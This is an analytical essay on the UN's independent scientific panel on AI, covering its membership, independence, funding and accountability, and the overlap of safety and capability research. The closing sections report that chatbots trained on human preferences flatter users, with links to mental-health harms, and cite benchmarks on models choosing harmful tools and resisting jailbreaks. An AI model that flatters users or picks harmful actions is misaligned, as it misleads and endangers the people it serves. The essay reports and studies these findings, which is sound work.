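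The US delegate called the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and said the US would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The charge of overreach is hard to sustain because the Panel can't regulate anything. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because applicants could read the criteria but the FAQ doesn't explain why those chosen met them better than the others.

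Ukraine supported the UN Panel but had "serious reservations" about one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject him without withholding support from the other 39. The vote authorised the members to carry out an assessment but gave governments little control over who they were.

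The United Kingdom's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The delegate of Cyprus, speaking for the European Union, called on them to uphold the UN Panel's independence and scientific excellence. China's delegate wanted them to treat countries' capacity to use AI as a core issue and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran's delegate asked that developing countries be heard. In the UN's summary, none of the four asked the members to listen to anyone outside governments, unless "countries" includes their populations.

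Seventy-two states did not vote. *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion piece in Envoy by a former official of the UN's nuclear agency, notes that small island states and smaller African countries were absent more often than others, and suggests they may have been quietly dissatisfied. That is possible, but the absences could also have practical causes. A mission with a handful of diplomats can't attend everything, and a state that falls two years behind on its UN dues loses its vote. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to get below that limit.

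### Seats, states and people

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one country for each of the 40 members. China, Germany and the United States have two members each and 34 other countries have one each, which leaves 156 UN member states with none. The table sorts the members by the regional groups the UN uses to share out posts, and compares each group's seats with the number it would have if seats were allocated in proportion to the number of states in each group.

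| Regional group | Member states | Seats | Seats in proportion to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and other | 29 | 15 | 6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 11 |
| African | 54 | 8 | 11 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 3 | 5 |

The Western group has 15 members, two and a half times its proportional share. It is a diplomatic category more than a geographical one, and includes members from Australia, Israel and Türkiye. African states are still much better represented here than in the earlier AI initiatives.

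The 40 seats are not distributed in proportion to population. If they were, each would represent about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, and India, with about 1.45 billion, would have seven. It has one, and the nationality limit would stop it from ever having more than two. Germany has two for about 84 million people, which is about 35 times as many seats per head as India. Indonesia, the fourth most populous country, has no member, while Saint Kitts and Nevis has one for fewer than 50,000 people.

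Nobody proposed allocating the seats by population, and it would work badly. Only seven countries have 205 million people or more, and they would take about half the seats, leaving the rest for some 186 states. A limit on the number of experts of each nationality protects small countries at the expense of people in large ones. Rahimi-Midani instead objects that the limit may exclude first-rate researchers, especially those with two nationalities.

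How much the imbalance matters depends on how members make decisions. Bengio told the Assembly that they look for consensus, and they don't vote on behalf of their countries. At the end of drafting, each member could approve the text or have a disagreement stated at the end of the report, and nobody recorded one. But Bengio also said that no member could veto the majority's view. A member who is the only one to see a problem can record her dissent, but she has to persuade colleagues before it becomes a finding. India's one member may find that easier than India's share of the seats suggests, if members from Pakistan, Uganda or Brazil have seen the same problem at home.

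### What a nationality represents

At least 11 of the 40 members have their main post outside the country under which the UN lists them. The members for Latvia and Senegal teach at Princeton, and those for Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis also work at American universities. The member for Nigeria works at a Canadian university, and the member for Burkina Faso works in Luxembourg. This count is cautious because it relies on short biographies, some of which give no location while others give two.

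Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, used other public information to identify where all 40 members were based. He found that more than half were in Europe or North America, including nine in the United States and four in the United Kingdom. Eight members are African nationals, but only three are based in Africa. Vukosi Marivate and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende work in the countries they are listed under, South Africa and Uganda, while Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is Ethiopian and runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

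Some members can therefore be correctly counted under more than one place. Mennatallah El-Assady appears on the UN's list under Egypt but works in Zurich. ELLIS (2026), a network of European AI laboratories, celebrated her appointment and those of three of its other researchers as a contribution of European expertise.

Kherroubi Garcia doesn't think members lose their background when they move abroad. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton is still Senegalese, and knowing two countries may make her better at the job. The *Envoy* piece is more critical, arguing that most members studied at elite Western universities and that the UN has included people who moved abroad but not the institutions of the countries they left. It also claims that more than two-thirds of members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there, which is hard to check because the UN lists only one nationality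 per member.

An expert's nationality helps a body catch errors. A member who grew up in Dakar may notice that a study of "African users" covered only English speakers, wherever she now lives. Place of work probably matters more if the aim is to bring in research that others miss or to strengthen science in poorer countries. A member who works at a university in Dakar has students, colleagues and local projects there, and hears about results that no international journal has published.

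Governments and newspapers tend to treat the members as national representatives anyway. Yeni Şafak's *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat* (2026) reported the appointment of a physicist, Melahat Bilge Demirköz, as a national success, and the UN's own office in New Delhi headed its announcement *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. At the June briefing, Poland's delegate was "happy and proud" that a Polish citizen had a place. Brazil's went further and praised Teresa Ludermir for embodying the approach Brazil had long advocated. Ressa told the same meeting that the members' commitment was "not even to the countries we're from", though a member whose government takes an interest in her work may find that harder to say at home.

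### Disciplines and the people they study

About 31 of the 40 members work mainly in computer science, data science or AI engineering, judging by their UN biographies. The other nine include two physicists, a philosopher, a physician, an economist and a journalist. Kherroubi Garcia, who sorted the members somewhat differently, also found a clear tilt towards computing, and one member each from law, psychology and environmental science.

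Some computer scientists study how AI affects and serves people. Aleksandra Korolova works on AI's effects on society, and Rita Orji works on equitable AI. Marivate helped to found Masakhane, a research community for African languages, and Leslie Teo leads work on a language model for Southeast Asia. Marivate and Teo may be more useful to a patient whose hospital relies on machine translation than a compatriot who designs optimisation algorithms.

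Two members are closely linked with particular groups of people. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, has spent much of her career on children's rights in digital settings. Her knowledge of the research on what children do online gives them substantive representation that they could hardly get from anyone their own age, though she is neither a child nor accountable to children. Ressa told delegates in June that she was speaking "also as a victim". She had received an average of 90 hate messages an hour on social media, followed by legal cases, and said that her government was no longer trying to jail her. As a Nobel laureate, she is hardly typical of people who face online abuse, but she has direct experience of something that most of her colleagues know from studies.

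Other groups have no such link. None of the 40 biographies mentions a trade union, working conditions, disability or Indigenous peoples. The biographies are only a few sentences long, so a member may have experience that the UN left out, and one of the seven working groups deals with the economy, including labour. Still, no member's stated specialism is data work. These gaps have attracted less comment than geography and corporate ties. Kherroubi Garcia, Oweke and *Envoy* all examine the membership without raising them, although Oweke notes that four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

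Gender is the only characteristic on which the list nearly matches the world's population. Rahimi-Midani warned before the selection that equal numbers would mean little unless women also shaped the results. There are some signs that they do, since Ressa is co-chair and led the presentation of the work to governments. Her role doesn't show, however, whose arguments prevailed in the drafting meetings.

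### The people behind the AI Safety Report

Governments nominate the members of the AI Safety Report's advisory panel without an open competition, and the report has no nationality limit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 33 writers besides the chair and give each person's institution but not their nationality. Nearly all the institutions are in Europe or North America, including Stanford, Oxford and several small organisations that specialise in AI risk. None is in Africa or Latin America, and the only one clearly in Asia is Concordia AI in Beijing. Because the two bodies publish different facts about their experts, a direct comparison overstates how international the UN Panel is relative to the report. The report's writers would look more international if it listed their nationalities, and the UN Panel looks less international when Kherroubi Garcia counts its members' workplaces.

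The government nominees come from more places. In July 2025 a British government notice, *International AI Safety Report*, named 28 advisory panel members from individual countries, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia. More than half held posts in ministries, public agencies or government advisory offices. Kenya sent a deputy director from its communications ministry. The United States sent a lawyer from its Commerce Department, though the February 2026 report does not list it among the nominating countries. Brazil, Chile, China and India were among the countries that chose academics.

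The AI Safety Report gets its expertise from its writers and its geographical breadth from its advisers, while the UN Panel's members supply both. A Kenyan official can tell the report's writers that they have misunderstood how Kenyans use AI, but the writers decide how to respond. On the UN Panel, Nakatumba Nabende writes and signs off on the text herself. If geographical breadth should affect the content, the UN's arrangement is stronger.

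Neither arrangement brings in many people from outside professional circles. Around 30 organisations reviewed the AI Safety Report for civil society, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the African Centre for Technology Studies and RAND. Most are research or policy organisations, and none is a trade union. At least four of the UN Panel's 40 members, including Bengio, have also had roles in the AI Safety Report. Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the report, and Balaraman Ravindran, the UN Panel's member from India, was India's nominee to the report's advisory panel.

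### Whether resemblance improves an assessment

Kherroubi Garcia expects members with different backgrounds to notice different things, which is one argument for a varied membership. Ressa's account of the drafting offers some support. She told the General Assembly that the debate ranged from risks to opportunities, and that members from the "global majority" had a strong voice in looking for opportunities. If she is right, a panel drawn only from rich countries would have written a different and possibly gloomier report.

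A diverse panel may also win more trust. The British delegate said the UN Panel's legitimacy depends partly on its ability to reflect diverse perspectives, and governments may find it harder to dismiss a finding about their region when someone from the region helped write it. But diversity could also help a mistaken finding win wide acceptance.

People can accept that background matters and still doubt that a seat on a panel will achieve what others hope. Forty professors, research directors and executives have a good deal in common, whatever their nationalities. Many trained in the same few countries, publish in the same journals and meet at the same conferences. A member from Nigeria may differ more from a Lagos market trader than from a colleague in Canada. Even a member who knows that a problem exists may have no study to cite. In June, the European Union's delegate raised a similar concern,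 asking the co-chairs how they would capture AI's effects in countries where data is scarcer.

One criticism of the Preliminary Report suggests that its priorities depended more on members' research interests than on their nationalities. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the report gives prominence to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and covers the inequalities and scattered harms of existing systems much more thinly. They think this emphasis reflects the research agendas of some of the best-known members. If so, a few senior scientists did more to set priorities than the eight African members and ten members from Asia and the Pacific. The evidence is only suggestive, since members may have stressed these risks because they judged them the most serious. Tucker and colleagues themselves complain that readers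 can't tell which explanation is right, because the members did not publish how they ranked their topics.

No second panel wrote a report from the same evidence, so there is no clean way to test what 40 different members would have written. The AI Safety Report is a poor comparison because it covers a narrower subject and has the same chair as the UN Panel. But the Panel relies on existing research, which suggests that variety is likely to help most when it brings in members who know work the others don't read, or who can recognise when a study has misdescribed the people in it. A specialist in labour or disability would probably contribute more in these ways than another computer scientist from an unrepresented country, though the resolution has a rule about nationality but not about expertise in either subject.

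Forty seats are too few to represent every group with a stake in AI, however carefully officials fill them. During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the experts take advice from a separate civil society council. The council would have let people contribute what they knew without having to be among the world's leading AI experts.

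## Independence from governments, companies and donors

A civil society council could advise the UN Panel without threatening the Panel's independence, as long as the Panel's members remained free to reject the advice. A scientist is independent of a government if it can't tell her what to conclude, or reward or punish her for her conclusions. She may be independent of her government but not of her employer or the foundation that funds her laboratory. Members of the UN Panel could face pressure from governments, AI companies, donors or the UN itself.

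### How governments lost a formal channel

In the 2025 negotiations, developing countries wanted a larger part in nominations. Oweke recalls that they also sought a "tenuous link" through which states could guide the UN Panel's administration and governance, an idea that richer countries opposed. He thinks experts lose credibility if governments interfere too much, but that governments may ignore experts who are entirely cut off from them.

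The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks and issued a series of texts, starting in February 2025 with the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities*. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, summarised the next two versions in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

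| Text (2025) | Who would choose the experts | Governments' channel to them |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | A selection committee would oversee open nominations | None specified |
| 19 March | The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts | The General Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee to contribute to the reports |
| 15 May | A committee of 20 would choose; states would nominate and elect half of it | A new "Plenary on AI" would meet twice a year and give the UN Panel input |
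| 4 June | The Secretary-General would propose a closed list, giving due consideration to nominations from states and others, for the Assembly to appoint | One discussion a year in the Assembly |
| 26 August (adopted) | The Secretary-General proposes a list, giving due consideration to states' nominations, and the Assembly appoints | Up to two discussions a year with the co-chairs |

States would have had the most influence under the May text, which gave them half the appointment committee and a standing forum for commenting on the experts' work. The June text removed both. Developing countries said they could not support the new version, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks. Global Partners Digital, which had liked the appointment committee, also criticised the June procedure as more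 "state-centric". That label is debatable because states lost their half of the committee that would have chosen the experts, although they could still nominate candidates, whom the Secretary-General had to consider, and the Assembly could accept or reject the resulting list.

The August compromise gave developing countries a little of what they had wanted. Among other things, it restored the weight given to states' nominations, which a July draft had dropped. Developing countries seem to have accepted the outcome, since the Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the Secretary-General's 40 names in February 2026.

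People outside governments had few chances to affect these texts. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists 12 sessions for member states between January and June 2025 and two for stakeholders, one of them only an information session. Organisations could also send written submissions for three weeks in February. Some continued to send comments after that, including CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, which responded to the March draft.

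Stakeholders also lost a role in the Global Dialogue late in the talks. The UN General Assembly's draft of 17 July provided for a declaration on AI governance that governments would negotiate and "all relevant stakeholders" could then endorse. A trade union, for example, could have signed it, or publicly refused and explained why. In the adopted version, governments seek common understandings among themselves and only have to take stakeholders' contributions into account.

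### What government approval would have changed

Two older bodies, the IPCC and IPBES (which assesses biodiversity research), give governments much more control. In each, a plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest and report preparation. Governments also help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. Oweke reports that an assessment cycle takes six or seven years at the IPCC and about three at IPBES, and that IPCC approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

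IPCC delegates approve the summary line by line. A government will find it awkward to later dismiss a sentence it has accepted, but Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. If the UN Panel worked this way, a government that uses AI to monitor dissidents could help edit the summary of research on surveillance, and the dissidents would have no seat at the meeting.

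*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), the Oxford proposal that included the civil society council, suggests a compromise. Independent experts would write the report, and a council of 40 elected states would approve it by a two-thirds majority. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text would also require a two-thirds majority. The proposal cites similar councils in civil aviation, with 36 states, and at the International Atomic Energy Agency, with 35.

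Under this plan, no single government could have blocked a finding, but any 27 governments on the council could have rewritten one. Approval would have been quick enough for an annual report. A single state could have added a footnote to record an objection, whereas the civil society council could have added one only if its members were unanimous, so a data workers' union would have needed the agreement of every other member organisation.

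The General Assembly resolution gives states no power to approve, amend or filter the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, although Tucker and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that it was unclear whether states might filter them. The Panel states in its FAQ that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

Governments can still have influence through individual members. The Assembly barred UN employees from the UN Panel but not people who work for or advise governments. Among the members, Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, according to the United Nations, and Andrei Neznamov heads Russia's national AI ethics commission. Neither post is evidence that a government tells its holder what to write, but each man could presumably lose his position.

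### Rules that outsiders have not seen

States could not agree on detailed principles, so they left the UN Panel without rules of procedure or instructions for adopting them. Oweke wrote in June 2026 that the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs would have to both write and administer the rules, which are separate jobs at the IPCC and IPBES.

Bengio described several of the members' working practices to the General Assembly, including the search for consensus and the right to record a disagreement. But the UN Panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure. The FAQ mentions none, and Tucker and colleagues found no explanation in the Preliminary Report of how members settle the content when they disagree. In October, three of the same critics listed "structural opacity" among their four main concerns in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker,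 Dignum and Ericson, 2026).

The European Union has a similar panel of independent experts, who help enforce its AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), they must adopt rules of procedure by simple majority and review them at least every two years. The UN Panel could adopt and review its own rules in the same way without government permission. Until it publishes its rules, someone who thinks its members ignored evidence can't tell whether they broke a rule.

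### Members who work for companies

Governments agreed more easily that the UN Panel should be independent of technology companies, and relied mainly on disclosure to achieve this. Morse and colleagues report that the March 2025 draft required experts to disclose their interests. The UN General Assembly's June draft only "encourages" candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. Three weeks later, negotiators made disclosure compulsory again but dropped those three adjectives.

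The adopted rule requires members to declare financial, professional and personal interests that "may affect impartiality or independence". It does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it does not specify who should judge them or what should happen to a member with a serious conflict. A member who told a UN office that she owned shares in an AI company could therefore help write about that company without breaking the rule.

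Oweke counts four members who work for large US technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. These ties are easy to miss because the UN lists members by nationality. Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, appears under Germany, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft under Ethiopia. Oweke's count leaves out Neznamov, whose employer, Sberbank, develops AI models in Russia.

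Morse and colleagues argue for involving industry professionals, who they say know more than anyone else about what AI systems can do and how they might fail. Their proposal would have kept current employees of companies and governments off the main expert committee, but allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. A Microsoft engineer could then share her knowledge with the Panel without helping to decide the final report's conclusions.

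The European Commission (2025) excludes all employees and contractors of AI providers from the EU panel. It has a stronger reason to do so than the UN does, because the EU panel advises on which models pose "systemic risk", a classification that brings legal duties for their providers. The UN Panel can't impose duties on anyone, but companies still have an interest in which risks it reports to governments.

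Banning company employees from a scientific body would not end its dependence on companies, because even academics with no company ties would depend on the research and evidence available. Companies fund much AI research, which in Oweke's view shifts the field toward commercial uses and away from studying effects on society. Tucker and colleagues write that the Preliminary Report warns about developers assessing the safety of their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them.

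The September brief on the OpenAI incident offers a limited test of whether the members are lenient towards companies. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson think they were, arguing that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the AI model and that the members should have put more weight on legal liability. However, the brief discusses civil liability as a way to make those responsible bear the costs. The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also presents the failure to follow "basic cybersecurity practices" as the immediate lesson, and quotes Bengio questioning how companies train AI agents. OpenAI probably would not have chosen either message. The focus on the model's behaviour may simply reflect the interests of a panel made up mostly of computer scientists.

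### Who pays

Voluntary donations support the UN Panel's work because the Assembly provided no new budget. The Preliminary Report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. Naming the donors may meet the resolution's requirement to make contributions public, but readers cannot tell whether any one donor paid for a small part of the year's work or most of it.

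Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that the UN Panel, which warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and companies, depends on three rich governments and a fortune made in technology. They stress that this dependence is not evidence that donors have captured the Panel. Their own article shows how a fuller disclosure might look, noting that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel and that the website publishing the article had received Omidyar money.

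The Omidyar Network also has a financial link to a company that the UN Panel studies. In 2024 it announced that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a *Guardian* disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet. The disclosure doesn't give the size of the holding. An investor in Anthropic has an interest in how governments see the company and its competitors, even if it never speaks to a Panel member.

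On 25 September 2026, after an investigation for the British newspaper *Byline Times*, Ahmed reported that the UN Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had since acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, 2026). No other outlet appears to have confirmed the investigation, although the Omidyar shareholding is separate evidence of one such tie. Acknowledging a conflict is different from conceding that it changed a finding, and any panel that requires its members to declare conflicts should expect some of them to have one.

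The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that an allegation of bias alone can undermine a fully competent panel's report. The UN Panel could answer such allegations more easily if it had already published its members' declarations of interest and the size of each donation.

The UN does not pay members, so an employer such as a university, a ministry or Microsoft in effect pays for much of the time they spend on the work. No list of donors includes these employers. An employer that disliked the results could ask its scientist to work on something else.

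Conflicts can also arise from public money. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a commentary on Bengio's roles in Britain, describes a £720,000 contract that the British government planned in April 2025 to give without competition to Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio founded. The government cited his position as chair of the AI Safety Report as one reason. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British programme that funds a research project he leads at LawZero, a non-profit. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but asks whether anyone checks the roles in combination.

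Kahl's question also applies to the UN Panel, because Bengio co-chairs it. The head of a safety laboratory may benefit if governments worry more about the dangers of AI, just as a company's employee may benefit if they worry less. People with either interest can still do honest work, and the resolution's reference to "professional" interests is broad enough to cover both.

### The UN as host

Governments also wanted to protect the experts from the UN. UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and Oweke writes that some of them lobby governments or give self-serving advice about the rules. By his account, states wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and did not want the secretariat to be in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

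The March 2025 draft named that office, the ITU and UNESCO as sources of support. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that negotiators removed all three names in June. The Assembly eventually asked for support from across the UN system. In practice, all three bodies provide it, with the digital office coordinating a secretariat that includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO.

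The UN says the secretariat provides logistical and administrative help and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", but does not direct the science. Substantive support goes beyond the role that Oweke says governments intended. Part-time members need help searching the literature and preparing drafts, but whoever does that work can influence what the members read. The digital office also handles press enquiries about the UN Panel's work. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the scientists and this office because it has its own policy aims.

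In July 2026 the ITU was also setting up a commission on AI whose members included the heads of Salesforce and Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams, an American news site. Nothing links that commission to the UN Panel's findings, but the ITU was helping scientists to assess the industry while bringing its executives together in Geneva.

UN status also protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say or write in the role. They serve as "experts on mission", a legal category that carries this immunity under a 1946 convention. The protection matters to someone like Ressa, who has faced a series of legal cases over her journalism. But it also prevents a person who believes a report has misdescribed her from suing the members who wrote it. The Secretary-General can waive the immunity if it would obstruct justice.

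### Answering to the public without taking orders

The rules that protect members from improper pressure also protect them from people with fair complaints. For example, data workers can't dismiss a member for ignoring working conditions, just as a government can't dismiss her for reporting that it misuses face recognition. The General Assembly can at least question the UN Panel's co-chairs and change the Panel's mandate in 2027, but people affected by AI can do neither.

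An early proposal to the UN from the AI Policy Lab (2025), the Swedish research group to which Tucker and Dignum belong, would have made the UN Panel accountable to "the needs of local organisations and society". Unless particular people can demand an explanation from the Panel's experts or remove them, this amounts to asking the experts to act in the public's interest as they understand it.

Independence and accountability conflict less when accountability comes after the decision. Nobody may tell a judge how to rule, but she must give reasons and step aside from cases involving companies whose shares she owns. Several proposals would apply the same idea to the UN Panel.

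Publishing members' declarations of interest is the simplest measure. Tucker and colleagues compare three existing practices. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues favour the fullest disclosure, which would show whether a member of the UN Panel held shares in an AI company or received research money from one. The short official biographies may leave this out.

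Disclosure would not have settled Ukraine's objection to Neznamov, because his posts were already public. It could also harm a member from a repressive country who had to reveal, say, a grant from a foreign human rights foundation. The UN Panel could avoid this harm by publishing members' financial interests in AI companies and letting a committee review more sensitive interests privately.

Tucker and colleagues also want that kind of committee to be able to make members step aside. Every member can read the other groups' drafts and approves the whole report, so a Microsoft employee would have to stay out of both writing and approving passages about Microsoft. That would be easy enough, because dozens of colleagues could take over. The rule would become unworkable if it covered every professional interest, because Bengio might then have to step aside whenever the members discussed AI safety.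 For interests that broad, balancing the team of authors makes more sense, and Tucker and colleagues recommend that too.

Open review would give outsiders more than disclosure does. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN Panel to publish the evidence people submit and its responses to expert feedback. Suppose a nurse submitted a record of errors in AI-translated discharge instructions, and the Panel replied that one ward was too small a sample. The Panel would still be free to reject her evidence, but she would know to collect records from more wards. Readers could also use the published replies to check whether the Panel accepted comments from companies more often than comments from individuals like her.

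The main drawback is the time this takes. Companies have the resources to send hundreds of comments, and the unpaid members may not be able to answer each one. The secretariat could sort comments into groups and draft replies, but this would give the digital office more of the influence that governments did not want it to have. Members would at least have to check the secretariat's groupings.

Tucker and colleagues also propose publishing records of the members' deliberations. If the records named speakers, a government or employer could see who had argued for an unwelcome finding, and members might become more cautious. Publishing summaries of the arguments without names would avoid most of that risk.

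The resolution does not provide for recall, the power to remove a member before her term ends. Of the possible remedies, recall is the hardest to reconcile with independence. Affected publics have no electorate that could exercise it, so in practice the power would go to states. Ukraine could then have sought Neznamov's removal, but a government embarrassed by a finding could also have sought the removal of the member who wrote it. A safer rule would allow removal only for hiding an interest or failing to do the work, with an independent committee deciding each case. A data worker still could not remove an expert who had ignored her, so a right to submit evidence and receive a reasoned answer would help her more.

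## Safety research and the pace of capability progress

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could give the data worker a reasoned answer only if someone had done the research to support one. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, or easier to understand, test and direct, while capability research is meant to make them able to do more. The Panel's central warning in its Preliminary Report of July 2026 was that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities.

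### Where the two kinds of research overlap

These definitions depend on what researchers intend, but a technique can have unintended effects. Training on human feedback is an example. Data workers compare two chatbot answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model.

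Safety researchers wanted the method because people can often recognise good behaviour they can't define. Nobody has written a complete rule for when to help with a chemistry question, but a person can usually tell a helpful answer from a dangerous one. The same training also made language models better at following instructions and holding a conversation, so companies could sell them as products. But it created a new hazard, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI traces chatbots' sycophancy, their tendency to flatter users and confirm their beliefs, to this preference. It links sycophancy to severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

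Capability research can also make people safer. Attackers can use AI models that find flaws in software, but so can the people who repair it. The UN Panel reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

A researcher's intentions are therefore a poor guide to how her work affects safety. Another test is whether the work improved safety more than it improved everything else.

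### What safety benchmarks measure

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies that approach to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. It examines whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means that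 the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good replies in a conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
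| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at about that level is hard to distinguish from another capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company could raise its score on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one such result on a version of a bias test whose scores correlated with capability at 0.77.

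The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it expresses 70% confidence. Across language models, one standard measure of calibration had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score also rewards a model for getting more answers right, so a company that used it to compare models would mostly be reporting accuracy.

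A property that correlates highly with capabilities can still be valuable. A patient with AI-translated discharge instructions benefits from a more accurate model, whatever anyone calls the research behind it. Ren and colleagues argue that capability research will probably deliver such improvements anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse as models improve. Their method can't establish causes, because the same correlations would appear if the companies that train the largest models also put the most work into safety. They also left out areas that had no established benchmarks, such as transparency.

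Research since 2024 gives more reason to treat safety and capability as separate. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most prone to harmful choices, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly capable but behaved much more safely. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compares 18 models and finds that safety does not improve steadily between versions of a model. It attributes the changes largely to safety training and specialised tuning. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvement would predict.

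Developers can evidently make a model safer without waiting for it to become more capable, but measuring the result is still difficult. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. On one of them, always answering "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Two also seemed to show a trade-off among seven models, but it disappeared when the researchers included all 18. If a government buys the model with the best safety score, its choice may therefore depend on which benchmark it consults.

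### Papers, staff and money

Counts of published papers are the most detailed measure of how much safety research there is. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an online analysis, covers nearly 56,000 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers about 69,000 from ten conferences, including three on ethics and society. Both use a language model to sort papers by title and abstract. *Brainrot* (2026), an article on AI's effects on skills and addiction, uses a broader definition of safety.

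| Count | What counts as safety research | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Work on advanced AI and misalignment, but not fairness, truthfulness or general reliability | 0.3% (2019) to 8.3% (2026, two of the three conferences) |
| Silva | Work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, but not discrimination or privacy | 0.5% (2020) to 6.4% (2025) |
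| *Brainrot* | A wide range of threats, with information hazards the largest group | About 9% (2022) to 12% (2025) |

All three show growth, and they differ partly because they use different definitions. The growth is recent enough that older descriptions are out of date. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a project that tracks research worldwide, uses data that end in 2023. Safety research is now a small but established part of the work at leading conferences.

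The other nine-tenths of papers include work on fairness and reliability as well as capability research. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the online analysis, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only nine are about control, which aims to keep a system in check even if it is untrustworthy.

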